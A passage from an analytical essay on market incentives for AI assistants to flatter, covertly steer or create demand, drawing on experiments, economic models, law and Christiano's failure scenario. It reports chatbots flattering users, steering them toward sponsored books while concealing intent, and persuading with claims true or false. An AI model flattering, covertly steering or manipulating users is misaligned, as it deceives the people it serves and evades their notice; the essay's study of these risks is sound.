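Any AI assistant can satisfy a taste for flattery, so a company that cultivated this taste would also help its rivals. Attachment to one particular assistant is closer to the case of the sole seller. If a user values an assistant because it has a record of her projects and her family, a rival with an equally good model can't sell her the same thing. It is uncertain how strong such attachments become. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, access to past conversations mostly made no difference, although a month is a short time to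 build up a shared history. If users could take the whole record with them to another company, rivals could satisfy this want too.

### Competition to exploit weaknesses

Competition may also make matters worse. In *Phishing for Phools*, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller (2015) argue that as long as there is profit in it, sellers will systematically exploit people's ignorance and psychological weaknesses to get them to do things that serve the seller but not themselves. They write that markets will take advantage of weaknesses that can be "profitably generated and primed" (quoted in strategy+business, *A Good Barrel for Bad Apples in Business*). This can happen without malicious managers because, as a review in The New York Review of Books explains, firms that decline to exploit people lose out to firms that do.

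By this reasoning, if users prefer flattery, a developer that trains its assistant to be candid will lose users to one that trains its assistant to flatter. The theory predicts what will tempt firms, but it poorly predicts how often they succeed. In the study of television advertising, most of the 288 brands lost money on their ads.

Firms also sell protection against exploitation. *Phools and Their Money*, Kling's sceptical review of the book, offers spam filters as a counterexample. But email users know they hate spam, so they look for a provider that blocks it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described a flattering chatbot as objective, and people who believe they already have an impartial adviser won't look for another.

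*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that exploits its users' mistakes without changing their tastes. The platform offers a user one product at a time, and each product is either good or bad. A bad product normally disappoints her before long, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive feature hides their faults for a while. A mobile game with impressive graphics and easy early wins might be one. The user knows that glossy products exist but can't tell which they are. The platform can tell from its data on similar users, but she doesn't realise this.

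For example, suppose a good product is worth $1 per use and a bad one nothing, half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user will pay 50 cents for a product she hasn't tried. If she uses it for a long time without disappointment, she can rule out an ordinary bad product, so she puts the chance that it is good at two in three and will pay 67 cents. A product that the platform knows isn't glossy has a one-in-three chance of disappointing her, and then she will stop paying. A glossy product won't disappoint her while the gloss lasts, so the platform earns more by selling her that one, even though it is worthless.

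If gloss fades quickly, the platform gains little from glossy products and uses its data to steer the user toward better ones, which leaves her better off than if it had no data. If gloss lasts, she is worse off, and a wider range of products can hurt her further by giving the platform more glossy ones to choose from.

This suggests that competition should restrain AI assistants better in programming than in advice about a quarrel, because someone who follows advice not to apologise may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

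### Informed buyers and their agents

The model also gives some support to the view that buyers can look after themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if users treated any departure from the product they rate highest as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not exploit its extra knowledge. Buyers can also read reviews and, increasingly, ask an AI agent to compare products. An agent can read every review and the whole contract, and it is not affected by winning music.

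Reviews are best at exposing faults that buyers notice. Buyers who have acquired a taste for a product will judge it by that taste, and those who own a product with surface appeal will praise it until the appeal fades.

A different weakness of agents is that someone other than the user may be paying for them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them. With the search engine, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, barely more than the roughly 20% expected if promotion had no effect. With the chatbot, 61.2% did. Most participants did not detect the steering, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly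 reduce it.

The chatbot redirected people from one book to another, which is much less than giving them a taste for reading, and they may have enjoyed the sponsored book just as much. But chatbots might also create new demand. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of someone who wants to spend a weekend nearby. Unlike a shop's list of items "frequently bought together", the chatbot can respond to her plan by mentioning the unpredictable local weather, suggesting better places a short flight away, and sending her to an affiliated travel agent.

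### What persuasion costs

A chatbot may persuade people far more cheaply than television advertisements do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading AI models and people persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

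| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted agreement (0–100 scale) | Points by which AI did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

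The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

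In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23. The £1 limit makes the canvassers look like worse value than they would be on a doorstep. Still, a company whose chatbot is already talking to the customer pays very little to add a few persuasive sentences.

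Persuasion that usually fails can still be worthwhile if each attempt costs little. If an attempt in the two-goods example cost 0.02 instead of 2, only about one attempt in 150 would need to succeed, instead of two in three.

Such persuasion may not change tastes permanently. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

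These were also opinions about policy, and the AI changed them mainly by supplying claims, true or false, which is closer to informing or misinforming people than to changing what they value. An effect that fades within months is still valuable to anyone selling a book or a flight, because they have to persuade the customer only once. It is less useful to a supplier that needs a lasting taste, unless using the product sustains that taste. If a chatbot persuades someone to try a habit-forming product, each use adds to her stock of past consumption, whereas an opinion about policy is not reinforced in this way.

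An assistant can also return to the same subject every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. That would reveal more about tastes than measuring the effect of a single conversation again.

### Leaving, and noticing a reason to leave

Users can leave an AI assistant more easily than they can leave TikTok, because an assistant's value to them depends little on who else uses it and several companies sell similar ones. This ease of leaving is probably the strongest restraint on assistants at present.

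Companies can weaken it, however. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) distinguishes between keeping customers by giving them a service they value and deliberately locking them in. It gives the example of Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, which make their platforms harder to leave by letting people use one account to sign in to many other websites.

An assistant's memory makes its answers more useful, but it also means that a user who switches to a rival has to explain everything again. If avoiding that is worth $5 a month to her, the company can charge up to $5 more than a rival with an equally good model, or let its service become worse by an equivalent amount, before she switches.

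Reputation restrains a company only if customers notice what it is doing. Users noticed that the GPT-4o update flattered them, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Few of the people choosing e-books noticed that the chatbot was steering them, and detection fell below 10% when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent.

*Artificial Influence* (2023) observes that AI systems don't have reputational concerns the way humans do. The companies that own them do, but a company's concern for its reputation changes a model's behaviour only when someone turns it into a test, an instruction or a training signal. OpenAI said it saw no effect on its measures of consumer trust in its early trial of advertisements in ChatGPT. It also says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which would explain that result. But trust would also hold up if a company steered its users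 too subtly for them to notice.

### What the law covers

Laws apply to the company, so they can cover harm done by a trained model as well as by a salesman. The verdict against Meta and YouTube is an early example, as are the new laws on companion chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Union brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of its Digital Services Act, making it the first chatbot in that tier. According to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*, OpenAI has four months to comply with rules that require it to identify and reduce risks, including those to users' physical and mental wellbeing.

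Laws against deception and demonstrable harm do not easily cover changes in taste, because tastes can be changed without either. Even the ruling against the cigarette companies rested on deception. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a draft of the EU's AI Act that prohibited subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. An assistant that openly and gradually gave someone a taste for spending time with it would not obviously break that rule.

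Franklin and colleagues argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone may be glad to come to love opera through a course she signed up for, but object to developing a taste for gossip from a feed she opened to check the weather. A law based on this idea could require companies to get users' consent before trying to change their tastes, but it would do little about companies that change them unintentionally.

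Regulators may at least find evidence easier to obtain than it was with cigarettes, where courts had to rely partly on old memos. A developer can keep records of what it rewarded in training and how different versions of a model performed. An inspector with access to the models could also run new tests.

### Who chooses the reward

It is fairly easy to measure whether a message persuaded someone, and much harder to measure whether it helped her find out what was true. Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will widen this gap, because it is particularly good at pursuing easily measured goals. He expected companies that used it to pursue profit to end up manipulating consumers, while the measures of success kept improving.

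In the comments under his post, Christiano considered rewarding an AI system for actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. He thought such a system could probably avoid obvious disasters such as killing people. But the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and by then the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. This was one way to fail, and he thought people would more likely than not solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

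The natural reply is that a developer, unlike a market, can choose a different reward. Only a change in the law could stop cigarette companies from earning money by selling cigarettes to people who want to quit. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o because it controlled the model. Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, went further. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to immediately use it to improve alignment and largely reverse manipulation such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks.

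This reply is persuasive when a developer notices the problem early and can afford to fix it. But OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good before the GPT-4o update, and a developer that gives up a profitable reward may lose users to a rival that keeps it. Changing course also becomes harder as people depend more on a system. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people could no longer roll back the change because almost everyone doing anything, including the AI systems, would oppose it.

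Today's assistants are nowhere near that, but their developers could face a milder version of the same difficulty. Users who have come to like a flattering assistant will judge a more candid one by that taste, and many will complain that the assistant has become worse.

### What each source of revenue rewards

A developer's willingness to change the reward depends partly on how it makes money. OpenAI has several sources of revenue, and each gives it different reasons to create demand.

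| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | How creating demand could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly subscriptions | People who keep paying | Attachment to one assistant, though long conversations only add to costs |
| Contracts with businesses | Managers who renew | Work that looks good to managers, who may not use the assistant themselves |
| Charges for each use, mainly to software developers | More text processed | Answers longer than the task needs, if the customer doesn't check |
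| Advertising | More conversations in which people might buy something | More frequent use, and new wants that advertisers can serve |

In early 2026, OpenAI's finance chief said about 60% of its revenue came from consumers and 40% from businesses, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. A business that pays for each use can measure whether the work gets done, so it is harder to satisfy with flattery than someone seeking marriage advice.

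In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements among American users of the free version and of Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that by the end of August the advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That was about 2.5% of the company's revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*, which also reports that Anthropic has kept advertisements out of Claude.

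More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is less than $1 per user. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year, so for now OpenAI gains far more by winning a subscriber than by showing someone a few more advertisements. That could change if advertising grows as the company expects. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI told investors it expected $100 billion from advertising by the end of the decade, which would be close to $100 a year for each of today's users.

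According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI says that it labels advertisements clearly and keeps them separate from the answers, and it has promised always to offer a plan without them. If the company keeps to this, advertisers can't buy recommendations, which they effectively could in the e-book experiments. But Asianet Newsable reports that the advertisements appear when a user seems to want to buy something. OpenAI therefore has a financial incentive, whether or not it acts on it, for its assistant to turn more conversations toward shopping, even if the assistant never favours a sponsor.

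Revenue affects a model only through what the company chooses to measure and reward. If a company funded by subscriptions trains its assistant on thumbs-up ratings, it can still end up with one that flatters users. A company funded by advertising could train its assistant on whether people are glad a month later that they took its advice, but it would earn less whenever good advice led them to buy less.
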